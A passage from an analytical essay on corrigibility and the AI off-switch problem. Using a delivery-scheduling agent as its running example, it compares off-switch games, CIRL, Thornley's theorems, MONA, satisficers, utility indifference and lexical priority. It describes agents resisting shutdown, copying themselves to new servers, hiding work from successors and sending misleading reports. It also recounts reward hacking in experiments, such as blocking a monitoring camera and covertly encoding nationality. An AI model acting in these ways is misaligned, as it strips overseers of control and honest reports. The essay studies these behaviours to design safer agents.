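Suppose we choose β so that this human is wrong 10% of the time when a whole unit of value is at stake. With 0.01 at stake, the human is wrong about 49% of the time. If m is 0.01, the robot defers only when its standard deviation is above about 0.095, almost ten times the expected gain. With the fixed error rate, a standard deviation of 0.012 was enough.

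An overseer may also choose wrongly because he doesn't know what the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who share a goal but each see only part of the situation. If the delivery agent has just found a much shorter route that the overseer hasn't seen, his request to stop is weaker evidence that stopping is better.

### Does the uncertainty shrink with the gain?

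After five hours, the delivery agent has 0.007 left to gain. Whether it defers depends on what it is still unsure about.

The agent may be unsure only about how much more the schedule will improve. Since it keeps the best version it has found, more planning can't make the schedule worse. L is then zero however large this uncertainty is, and the agent expects to lose by deferring to any overseer who might make a mistake.

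The agent may also think the overseer could have a reason to stop it that is unrelated to the schedule. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.5% chance on any night that someone badly needs the computer, in which case continuing does harm worth 1 on the schedule's scale. Otherwise, continuing is worth R(t). The overseer knows whether someone needs the computer, but he gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time.

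A request to stop raises the agent's probability that someone needs the computer from 0.5% to about 4.3%. After one hour, the agent still has 0.37 to gain, so it prefers to continue despite the request. After five hours, it has only 0.007 to gain, so it prefers to stop because a 4.3% chance of doing harm worth 1 outweighs that gain. Given the request, the agent begins to prefer stopping at about 3.1 hours.

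The table shows how likely a good reason for stopping must seem beforehand if a request is to persuade the agent.

| Hours worked, t | Residual gain, R(t) | Smallest prior chance of a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.55% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.07% |

As in the rota example, diminishing returns make the agent easier to stop. The later the request comes, the weaker the suspicion it needs.

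There is a limit to how unsure a designer should make the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received imperfect information about what its human wanted. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. For example, a delivery agent that thought every route improvement might be a disaster would be easy to stop but would plan few routes.

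### Agents that are sure of the wrong thing

The single-minded delivery agent lacks the required uncertainty because the overseer's reasons have no bearing on its goal. It may understand that he needs the computer and still resist shutdown for a gain of 0.007.

An agent can also be built to serve people and still start from mistaken beliefs about them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines this problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn. In the paper's example, a course of action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on a hidden fact. One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the system value the bad case at 54 instead of −50.

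The faulty system assigns the action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are better than shutting down, so whatever it learns about the hidden fact, it ignores an instruction to shut down. The human loses 50 in 5% of runs, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No run can bring the human more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value however the human plays it, even with a shutdown instruction added.

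The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is still correct, but it assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about what the human might want. An overseer most needs the off switch when part of the system is wrong, and that part may be the one that interprets the request. The paper therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program contained serious mistakes. The module alone would not stop a faulty system from working around it.

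In the delivery example, a mistaken prior would be enough to cause the problem. Suppose the true chance that someone needs the computer is 0.5%, but the programmers have set the agent's prior at one in a million. A request would raise the agent's estimate to about nine in a million. It would then keep resisting for more than eleven and a half hours, until its residual gain fell below 0.00001.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in a version of the game where the robot learns the human's preferences from the human's messages. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper warns against building AI systems on machine-learning models that give an estimate and ignore how uncertain it is. The delivery example suggests that uncertainty alone isn't enough,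 because the agent with the mistaken prior also has some uncertainty.

### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent may refuse to defer even without a programming error. He adapts an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average, so Rob asks.

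Rob gains only 0.5 by asking, even if Alice's answer always reflects what she prefers. If it fails to do so with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better to book the room without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. Her answer might be wrong because the line is bad, she is lying or she is deceiving herself.

Rob is hard to overrule because the possible loss is small compared with the expected gain. For the delivery agent, that balance changes during the night. If it thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a good reason to stop, then after one hour it will, much like Rob, defer only to an overseer who is wrong at most about 1.3% of the time. After five hours, it will defer to one who is wrong up to about 43% of the time, because obeying a mistaken request then loses it only 0.007, while ignoring a sound one does harm worth 1. Neth's objection is therefore much less serious for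 work that is nearly finished, provided the agent has a reasonable prior.

Neth doubts that we can count on that. People turned to uncertain agents partly because a correct objective is so hard to write down, and he thinks a correct prior is presumably just as hard. He grants that an agent with a sensible prior may be right to overrule a confused human, but the same reasoning looks bad from outside if the prior is strange. He is not reassured by the suggestion that agents would at least defer in most cases, because one failure could be irreversible and misleading signals are too common for us to assume that failures will be rare.

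His other argument concerns the value of learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result with a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem holds for an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead it. An agent that isn't sure it will revise its probabilities correctly may also prefer not to learn, and exact revision can take an impractical amount of computing.

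Even an agent that always wants to learn may not want to defer. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, Rob loses nothing by hearing her answer, but he will book the hotel whatever she says. By deferring, he would give up the option of ignoring her.

An agent might also keep itself running so that it can learn. In the example with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.32. If the robot could disable the switch, find out exactly what continuing is worth to the human and then decide for itself, it would expect 0.40. The human's advice is valuable to this robot, but it expects 0.08 less if it leaves the human in control. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot can learn about U only from the off switch, but they acknowledge that other sources of information might give it a reason to disable the switch first and learn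 afterwards.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* extends this to an agent that has learned everything it can about what people want. Its remaining uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer, and it behaves as if it had a fixed objective. An agent that foresees this may avoid shutdown now so it can pursue that objective later. This would do no harm if the agent were certain to learn the right values. But if its initial assumptions lead it to the wrong ones, people will want to stop it when it no longer treats their wishes as new information.

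Small remaining gains do limit this problem. After five hours, the delivery agent would gain only about 0.001 by disabling the switch and finding out for itself whether anyone needs the computer. Even a modest direct loss from doing so would outweigh that gain, and the agent may not have time to investigate before the vans leave. These limits would not apply to a longer task, or to one with more at stake for the people involved.

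### Preferences that depend on being asked

Thorstad approaches the question with an example about his dog, who picks up something disgusting in his mouth on a walk. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat it. But when Thorstad tells him to drop it, he does, because his preference conditional on the command is to drop it rather than keep it.

Under Thornley's first theorem, even a slight preference for continuing leads an agent to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Thorstad argues that the theorem describes only unconditional preferences. He adds an earlier step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. This request can change the agent's choice in two ways.

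An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing might do serious harm, so the agent may expect a better result from shutting down. The off-switch game uses this reasoning. All six of Thornley's conditions can still hold, but the agent now prefers the outcome in which someone presses the shutdown button.

The request can also make blocking the button an act of defiance, as well as a way to keep working. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may refuse to defy them even if it expects the same schedule either way. It then violates Thornley's condition that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button.

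Both changes matter most when little is left to gain. If resisting were certain to succeed, an agent that valued respecting the overseer's request at only 0.01 would still resist after one hour, with 0.37 to gain, but would comply after five hours, with less than 0.01 to gain.

The obvious reply is that Thorstad has assumed an agent that cares what people want. The single-minded delivery agent can understand the request, believe the overseer has excellent reason for it and still prefer to finish the schedule, just as it would without the request. The dog, by contrast, drops his find because he cares about his owner's approval, or at least about what happens when he disobeys.

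Thorstad says that people who use the theorem to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe need to give a reason to expect agents so indifferent to human wishes that they would ignore an emphatic warning. Thornley argues that it would be hard to make an agent that always does what we want, but Thorstad regards this as a much weaker claim. A well-meaning agent might often misjudge what people want without being indifferent to a plea to stop.

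He is right about the burden of proof, but his argument is more persuasive for catastrophes than for delivery schedules. A desperate warning is strong evidence of harm, while a routine shutdown command may mean only that the overseer thinks the schedule is good enough. An agent that is nearly certain the overseer is wrong about that learns very little from the command, so whether it stops depends on how much weight it gives to the request itself.

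### What tests on language models can show

Some language models have continued unfinished tasks despite a notice that they were about to be shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that this behaviour disappeared in its tests when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. The models also complied when the request came after they had finished the task, with nothing left to gain by continuing.

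These results suggest that the models were trying to finish what the user had asked for and were unsure which instruction took priority. That is less alarming than a drive to survive, but commenters on the post pointed out that it still fits the argument from instrumental convergence, since an interruption would have kept the models from finishing. The tests can show that a clear request outweighed this reason to avoid interruption in these models, but not that it would in an agent that gave no weight to requests. Thorstad also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from a few harmless tasks. The models' reasoning suggests that they often suspected a test, so they may not have believed anything was at stake.

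## Does it matter whether the agent cares about the outcome or the process?

An agent that gives weight to a request cares about something besides the schedule it ends up with. *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1997), includes such concerns in the theory of maximizing. It distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is the final result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the result came about, such as who chose it. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but he wouldn't rush to take it himself. He ends up in the same chair either way, but he can still be a maximizer as long as he ranks comprehensive outcomes.

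An outcome preference depends only on the resulting state of the world, while a process preference also depends on what the agent does to reach it. Suppose the delivery agent blocks a shutdown command and finishes with a schedule worth 0.993. If it has only an outcome preference for good schedules, it ranks that night equal to a night when no command came and it finished with the same schedule. An agent with a process preference can rank the night it blocked the command lower.

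Thornley's framework lets agents care about either the outcome or the process, because they have preferences over trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Only a separate condition in his first theorem rules out a dislike of tampering with the shutdown button.

But not every process preference makes an agent easier to stop. The delivery agent might care about its work in at least four ways, and how much it would lose by being shut down varies greatly among them.

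### Wanting the schedule finished

Suppose the agent wants a good schedule and doesn't mind who produces it. If a shutdown ends the work after one hour, the agent loses 0.37. If a successor continues the work and brings the schedule's value to 0.99, the agent loses only about 0.01. If resisting has even odds of success and directly loses the agent 0.01, it is no longer worth it when a successor will take over.

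But the agent has to believe the handover will happen. If it thinks the successor may never start, most of the 0.37 counts again. With the other numbers unchanged, it complies after one hour only if it is at least 97% sure that the successor will do the job.

The agent can even prefer to be replaced if its successor is better. If the vans leave after five hours, the agent will reach 0.993 by itself. A successor that takes over at one hour and works twice as fast will reach 0.9999. The agent then prefers the shutdown by about 0.007, and would cause it if doing so had no downside.

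Succession helps only when the overseer wants the work to go on. If the firm has lost the contract, nobody will take over, and the agent has the full 0.37 at stake again. An agent that doesn't mind who finishes can also arrange its own successor. Thornley mentions that future agents might resist shutdown by copying themselves to new servers. If the overseer switched off the original while a copy kept planning, this agent would lose nothing, but the work would continue against the overseer's wishes.

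### Wanting to finish it oneself

Someone doing a crossword may not want a friend to fill in the last answer, even though the grid would look the same. If the delivery agent similarly wants to finish the schedule itself, having a successor finish it would not satisfy that preference.

How much the agent loses depends on what it counts as its own achievement. If it values its own contribution, it keeps the 0.63 it produced in the first hour and loses 0.37, whatever the successor does. If it values only a schedule that it has completed itself, it is in the bridge builder's position, with the full 1 at stake until the last minute. The partial product is worth nothing to it, even though the firm can use it, so the threat to discard that product would not deter the agent. If the agent also minds someone else completing the schedule, it has a reason to hide the partial product from its successor.

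### Valuing the work

The agent might instead value the activity of planning routes. In *The Midlife Crisis*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya (2014) discusses a human problem involving the same distinction. He imagines a scientist who thinks that finding things out is worthwhile in itself. She solves one problem after another and begins to feel that her work is just endless striving. Answering every question wouldn't help, because then she would have nothing left to do.

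In his book *Midlife* (2017), Setiya calls an activity telic if it aims at a final state in which it is finished and used up, and atelic if it doesn't. Walking home is telic, and going for a walk is atelic. His cure for the midlife crisis, according to *The Midlife Crisis*, is to value atelic ends because they are inexhaustible.

That may be good advice for the scientist, but the same attitude is awkward in a delivery agent. Suppose the agent gets 0.1 from each hour of work in a ten-hour run and nothing from the schedule. Halfway through, it has 0.5 at stake, about 75 times as much as an agent that cares only about the schedule. The partial product is worth 0.993 to the firm, but this agent gets nothing from it. Its stake after t hours is 0.1 × (10 − t), which falls in a straight line however flat the performance profile has become. If resistance has even odds of success and directly lowers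 the agent's utility by 0.01, the agent resists until twelve minutes before the end.

The table compares these stakes in a ten-hour run.

| What the agent values | At stake after 1 hour | At stake after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule, with no successor | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Its own contribution to the schedule | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Having completed the schedule itself | 1 | 1 |
| Hours of work | 0.9 | 0.5 |

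Setiya quotes Aristotle's remark that nobody makes war for the sake of being at war, and that a man who made enemies of his friends to bring about a battle would seem murderous. Similarly, an agent that valued only the time it spent improving a schedule might disrupt a finished schedule so that it had something left to improve.

In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya says that most of what people do can be described both as pursuing an outcome and as engaging in a process, and that he will go on writing articles but with the aim of doing philosophy. An agent that values both is still a problem for the overseer late in the night. If the delivery agent values the schedule as before and also gets 0.01 from each hour of work, it has about 0.057 at stake after five hours, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from its small liking for the work.

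An agent might care only about how well it works while it is running, not how long it runs. If it valued only the average quality of its hours, and expected the coming hours to be like the past ones, it would lose nothing it wanted by being shut down.

### Caring about stopping when asked

Finally, the agent might care about acting rightly and regard stopping when asked as part of that. Suppose disobeying a stop command lowers its utility by w, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This weight joins the cost side of the resistance condition, so resisting pays when

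s × R(t) > c + w + d × Q(t).

With s = 0.5, w = 0.05 and no other cost, R(t) has to exceed 0.1, which it does only before about t = 2.3. The agent therefore accepts late shutdowns and resists early ones. A weight of 0.5 would remove early resistance as well, but only because the schedule can never be worth more than 1 and the attempt has only an even chance. The agent with the logarithmic profile still has 4.6 to gain after 99 hours if its planned end is at 9,999 hours. Half of that is 2.3, so it would disobey despite a weight of 0.5. To choose a finite weight that always suffices, a designer has to know the largest gain the agent will ever have in view. (Giving a stop request absolute priority would avoid this, at a price of its own.)

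It also matters that w penalizes disobedience rather than rewarding obedience. A reward would give the agent a reason to provoke a command late in the night, when it has little left to lose, just as the earlier bonus for being shut down would.

If the penalty applies only to refusing a command, the agent can avoid it by blocking commands before they arrive, so the penalty must also cover disabling the switch in advance. Even then, an agent that treats its own future disobedience as a bad result to minimize may break the rule early. If it expects to refuse two commands tonight, with a penalty of 0.05 each, it does better to cut the line now and incur a single penalty of 0.05. People who think it wrong to break a promise don't usually break one today in order to break fewer next week. To behave like them, the agent would need a preference about what it is doing now rather than about the total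 amount of disobedience in its history.

### Preferences over actions and histories

If a utility function can depend on an agent's whole history of actions, almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, an agent that always stops on command maximizes a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it does so and 0 to all others. Maximizing expected utility therefore doesn't by itself imply resistance to shutdown. The argument in the earlier sections also depends on the premise that the agent cares about outcomes.

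A designer might try to use this freedom to keep a capable planner's skill while removing its resistance to shutdown. The designer could give the new agent a score of 1 for doing whatever the single-minded planner would do in its place, except that after a stop command it would score 1 only for stopping. The new agent would plan just as well and obey any stop command it received. But the single-minded planner might disable the switch before any command came, and the new agent would copy that too unless the exception also covered disabling the switch.

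Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the general case in *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He describes an agent with preferences over future states as judging a course of action by how the world is after it ends, often long after. An agent with other kinds of preferences can take into account anything that happens along the way. He thinks agents can have both kinds, as people do. He sketches an AI that gives each plan one score for how well it fits the idea that there will be lots of paperclips and another for how well it fits the idea that the humans will remain in control. The AI then combines the scores and picks a plan that does well on both.

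The word "remain" matters because an agent that only wanted the overseer to be in control by morning could disable the switch at midnight, finish the schedule and repair the switch at dawn. An agent that wanted him to remain in control all night would rate that plan poorly. It would also give a poor rating to a plan to remove this preference from its own code, which is Byrnes's answer to the worry that a capable agent would do so.

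In the comments, one reader pointed out that earlier formal work by Soares and colleagues had already defined utility over complete histories, not just future states. In their model, a history consists of the agent's first action, what it observes and its second action. Allowing preferences over histories therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. Another reader found the proposal far too abstract and asked Byrnes to write down "the humans remain in control" mathematically, at least for a toy environment. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalize such concepts, although people use them all the time. He said he had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research was doomed, not to claim that he had a plan that works, and that he had become somewhat more sceptical of it over the previous two years.

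The critics have a point about the combined score in particular. If the AI takes a weighted average, "the humans will remain in control" has a finite weight, like w, and a large enough gain in paperclips can outweigh it. Byrnes leaves open that the combination could be more complicated, and the force of the objection depends heavily on how the AI combines the two.

### Training an agent to look one step ahead

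In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not have wanted.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest sum of present and expected future rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, favours the action with the highest value of

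(reward for this step) + (overseer's approval of this step).

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, and it must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if those actions make sense to the overseer in advance.

An agent has a control incentive over something if it could do better by controlling that thing directly. The paper proves that, at each step, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every present and future state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the present state, reward and approval. A MONA agent may therefore still have an incentive to mislead the person who gives the approval, but it has no incentive to set up a trick that would bring reward later.

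A far-sighted agent loses the whole residual gain when it is shut down, but a myopic one loses only the next step's marginal value. Suppose the delivery agent is rewarded for what each step adds to the schedule, less 0.05 if the overseer disapproves of what it did, and an attempt to block a shutdown command works half the time. With steps of one hour, the first step adds 0.632, and the agent resists until about 1.8 hours in. With steps of one minute, no step adds more than 0.017, so trying to block a command gains at most 0.008 on average, and the 0.05 penalty is enough to deter resistance all night. Short steps can therefore make a finite weight on disapproval sufficient, provided the overseer sees each step and doesn't approve of blocking the command because it would improve the schedule.

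One of Farquhar and colleagues' three experiments comes close to testing a shutdown command. In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a block going in. There are two blocks, so the agent can put one in front of the camera, keep the run going and score twice. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon learned to do this, in effect disabling the device that would have stopped them. The fully myopic agent pushed one block into the hole and finished. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, agents performed well at some horizons without tampering.

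The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, which makes the set-up rather artificial.

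In the other, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

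That success disappeared when approval was based on outcomes. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval for the rewriting step. The model again learned to covertly include nationality in its summaries, even though it was still optimizing only one step. An overseer who approved the delivery agent's steps based on how well the schedule turned out might reintroduce the incentive to resist in the same way.

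MONA doesn't prevent a reward hack that fits into a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognized the expected tests and returned the right answer for each. MONA removes a training incentive, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what an agent values. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a settled character might pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

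### Can people train a reliable aversion to resisting?

Thornley asks which preferences would keep agents both useful and easy to shut down, and whether people can train agents to have them. The agent that cares about stopping when asked has preferences that do this well, at least if w is large enough. Thornley's doubts are about whether people can train an agent to have them.

In his 2025 paper, Thornley names two aims for training. Full Alignment is making agents always do what people want, and Reliable Aversion is making them consistently averse to resisting shutdown. He considers both worth trying, as a first and second line of defence, but gives four reasons why training might fail to achieve them. The rewards may be wrong. Even if they are right, the agent may learn the wrong lesson. Nobody can yet check which lesson it has learned. And it may start working against its trainers partway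 through training.

An accident in the MONA experiments shows how loosely a reward can be connected to what a model learns. In one run of the loan task, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitoring reward, so they rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still didn't mention it and instead conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think this was because the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training began.

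Thornley attributes much of the difficulty to the complexity of what the agent has to learn. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people want. An agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not. Suppose the overseer is about to stop the delivery agent after two hours, but changes his mind when the agent sends him a progress report. The agent has done its job if the report is accurate, but it has resisted shutdown if the report leaves out a fault in the schedule. The run continues either way, so a trainer can't use that to tell the two cases apart.

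A small misunderstanding about which actions are wrong could undo much of the benefit of diminishing returns. Suppose the agent has learned that editing the settings file is wrong, and would lose 0.05 by doing it, but has not learned that a misleading report is wrong. After five hours, it won't edit the file for a gain of 0.007. But a misleading report carries no penalty, so if writing one has no other downside, any gain is enough reason to do it. A maximizer will look for actions the rule doesn't cover, and the earlier argument about resistance with no downside applies to them.

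Thornley's doubts count against relying on a learned aversion alone. They are also why he looks for conditions simple enough to state formally, which he expects to be easier to instil. But the doubts don't show that attempts to instil an aversion will fail. An agent that has mostly learned the right concept still complies in the cases the concept covers, and an agent that can't find a gap in the concept won't use it.

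### Are agents that care only about results cheaper or better?

People might also know how to build agents with suitable process preferences and choose not to, because results are often easier to reward than conduct. The firm can measure the length of tomorrow's routes automatically, but somebody has to review the night's work to see whether the agent did anything improper. Similarly, a trading firm knows its profit every evening but may not find out for years whether a court considers its trades legal.

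One fallback would be to train an agent on results, then train a second agent to imitate the first except where it breaks the rules. This would take two training runs, and someone would have to be able to stop the first agent in the meantime.

MONA has similar drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues say that, almost by definition, it earns less reward than ordinary training. Their example is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to have learned it, because no overseer would have approved. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, recommending better monitoring first, and proposed it for agents whose plans people can no longer judge.

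Byrnes expects an agent that cares partly about the process to be only modestly less powerful than one that cares purely about long-term results. For the delivery agent, we can calculate the part of this loss that comes from obeying. In the earlier example of a five-hour run with random interruptions, an agent that always stops loses about 0.088 of the schedule's value on average, or 0.39 if the task is all-or-nothing. Both figures overstate the firm's loss, since some of the interruptions will have been for good reasons. A firm that buys delivery schedules therefore loses rather little by insisting on an agent that stops when asked. Firms will be more tempted to do without such an agent for work like the bridge, where the agent also has the most to lose by being stopped.

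## Can an agent be built for which a small gain is not enough?

A learned aversion to resisting may be too weak, or may not cover some ways of resisting. Other proposals change how the agent chooses, or how it values being stopped, so that even an agent that cares only about its schedule would let the overseer stop it.

### Accepting anything good enough

Arbital describes a satisficer that may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Once it has such a policy, it has no reason to look for a better one. The broomstick with the cauldron, by contrast, still maximized its chance of success.

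Complying is worth Q(t) to the delivery agent, and Q(t) passes the threshold of 0.95 at about three hours. From then on, the agent can stop when asked and be satisfied. But resisting may reach the threshold too. Suppose resistance works half the time, directly lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 and carries no risk of discovery.

| Hours worked, t | Value of complying | Value of resisting | Acceptable plans |
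|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.806 | Neither |
| 2.75 | 0.936 | 0.958 | Resisting only |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.987 | Both |

Resisting becomes acceptable at about two and a half hours and complying half an hour later, so the agent resists during that half hour. At five hours a maximizer would comply, because resisting would gain it 0.0034 in expectation and lose it 0.01. The satisficer might resist anyway, because it ignores small losses as well as small gains. Late in the night it has to comply only if the direct loss from resisting and the chance of discovery add up to about 0.05 or more.

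At one hour, neither plan is good enough, so the agent has a reason to look for a more reliable way to block the command. A method that worked nine times in ten would be good enough.

A designer could make complying the default, so that the agent complies whenever complying reaches the threshold. The resistance condition then reduces to Q(t) < 0.95, and the agent accepts every shutdown after three hours, even if it would lose nothing by resisting. People hoped diminishing returns would produce this behaviour. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would make the safe period start at 55 minutes, but the agent might then deliver a schedule worth only 0.6.

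Arbital's main objection also applies to this version. A satisficer is as willing to build a maximizer, or become one, as it is to build another satisficer, if the plan is good enough. If the delivery agent hands the planning to a maximizing program at the start of the night, that program will resist a free shutdown at five hours for a gain of 0.007. The change can be small, because at many steps in its reasoning an agent can take the highest-ranking option as easily as a random good one.

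One partial answer is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of outcomes, weighted by how likely each would be if it did nothing. If the chance that somebody edits the settings file would otherwise be one in 10,000, the quantilizer can raise it at most 100-fold, to one in 100. According to Arbital, it is also less prone than a satisficer to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Its drawback is that it may deliberately fall short of a good result that would be very unlikely without its help.

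### Paying the agent to stop

Utility indifference leaves the agent a maximizer but gives it a finely tuned amount of utility when someone tells it to shut down. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe it as the first algorithm proposed for corrigibility, citing Stuart Armstrong's work from 2010 and later work by Soares and colleagues.

Let B be the payment. Complying is then worth Q(t) + B. Resisting yields Q(T) with probability s and otherwise Q(t) + B, less the direct cost c. If there is no risk of discovery, resisting pays when

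s × (R(t) − B) > c.

If B equals R(t) at every moment, the left side is zero and any positive cost makes the agent comply. Unlike the fixed bonus, this one shrinks through the night along with the residual gain.

Suppose the firm pays 10% too little, s is 0.5 and c is 0.01. At the start of the night, resisting has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the agent resists. At three hours the expected gain is only 0.0025, so it complies. The agent breaks even at about 1.6 hours, compared with 3.9 hours without a payment. If the firm pays 10% too much, the agent gains by causing its own shutdown, and if that also costs it 0.01, it will do so during the first 2.3 hours.

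Diminishing value shrinks both errors because they are percentages of a shrinking sum. But if the firm thinks the agent improves the schedule 10% faster than it really does, the payment is right at the start, too low in the middle and nearly right at the end. The agent therefore complies at first, resists from about 16 minutes until about 2 hours and 20 minutes, and then complies again. If the agent loses nothing by resisting or by causing a shutdown, any error decides its choice.

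Getting the payment exactly right isn't enough either, because the agent's choice then depends on whether avoiding the shutdown button has a slight disadvantage or a slight advantage. In the example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the system has the sign error described earlier one time in ten. If avoiding the button has a slight disadvantage, a sensible human can expect a result of 0.9 on average. If it has a slight advantage, the faulty system bypasses the button, and the human's expected result is negative whatever instructions he gives.

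The paper also considers two remedies. A very large reward for shutting down makes the faulty system stop, but it makes the sound one stop too, so the human gets nothing from either. The designer can instead keep the agent exactly indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative, and have it defer to the human whenever two options tie. But those two options would always tie, so the agent would always defer, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

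A risk of discovery helps more than one might expect. If the overseer catches an agent, discards its schedule and also withholds the payment, the agent loses Q(t) + R(t), the full value of the finished schedule, even in the first minute. The same is true of the bridge builder, which had nothing to lose before.

The payment also removes the agent's reason to keep a usable partial product. Thornley points out that Armstrong's agents behave as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down. Suppose the delivery agent can switch to a procedure that produces nothing for five hours and then a schedule worth 0.999 instead of 0.993. If someone stops it halfway, the payment makes up the full 0.999, so it switches. With interruptions at a rate of 0.1 an hour, as in the earlier example, the expected value of the firm's schedule falls from 0.905 to about 0.61. The firm could avoid this by basing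 the payment on the usual performance profile instead of the agent's output so far, but the payment would then be wrong whenever the agent's progress was unusual.

Carey and Everitt also point out that an agent with this design need not preserve equipment that only matters during a shutdown, and that it may create other agents that resist shutdown. A later version called causal indifference has the agent evaluate its plans as if something outside its control had set the instruction. The agent then has no reason to influence the instruction, but it has a reason to prepare for either instruction, so it has a reason to keep a partial product. It still has no reason to keep the overseer properly informed.

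### Putting the stop instruction first

A finite penalty for disobedience fails if the agent can gain enough by disobeying. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) illustrate this problem with an agent that gets a bonus for doing what the human says about shutdown. They show that the bonus works if it exceeds the largest possible difference in task value. A bonus above 1 is enough for one delivery schedule, but a month of schedules requires more than 30, and the required bonus keeps growing with the number of tasks.

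An infinite bonus would be large enough for any number of tasks, but it would make the agent useless. Every obedient plan would have infinite utility, so the agent couldn't tell a schedule worth 0.99 from one worth 0.

The trouble comes from the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers. Enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number. For example, 143 gains of 0.007 add up to slightly more than 1. If obedience and schedules are both measured in ordinary numbers, enough schedules will always outweigh a disobeyed command.

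Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each plan two scores, one for whether the agent follows the instruction about shutdown and one for the value of the task. The agent compares plans by the first score and uses the second only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Under this rule, called lexical priority, no second score, however high, can make up for a lower first score, so the Archimedean property no longer holds between them.

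Once the overseer has sent a stop command, the delivery agent complies at every hour of the night, and so does the agent with the logarithmic profile, which still has 4.6 to gain. Whether an agent complies doesn't depend on how much it could still gain or what it would lose by resisting. When there is no command, the agent can still choose the best schedule because every plan that keeps it running has the same first score.

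Absolute priorities can lead to absurd results when the agent is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to get coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They reply that a shutdown instruction is clearer than most moral rules, and that people can arrange for a safe state afterwards, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

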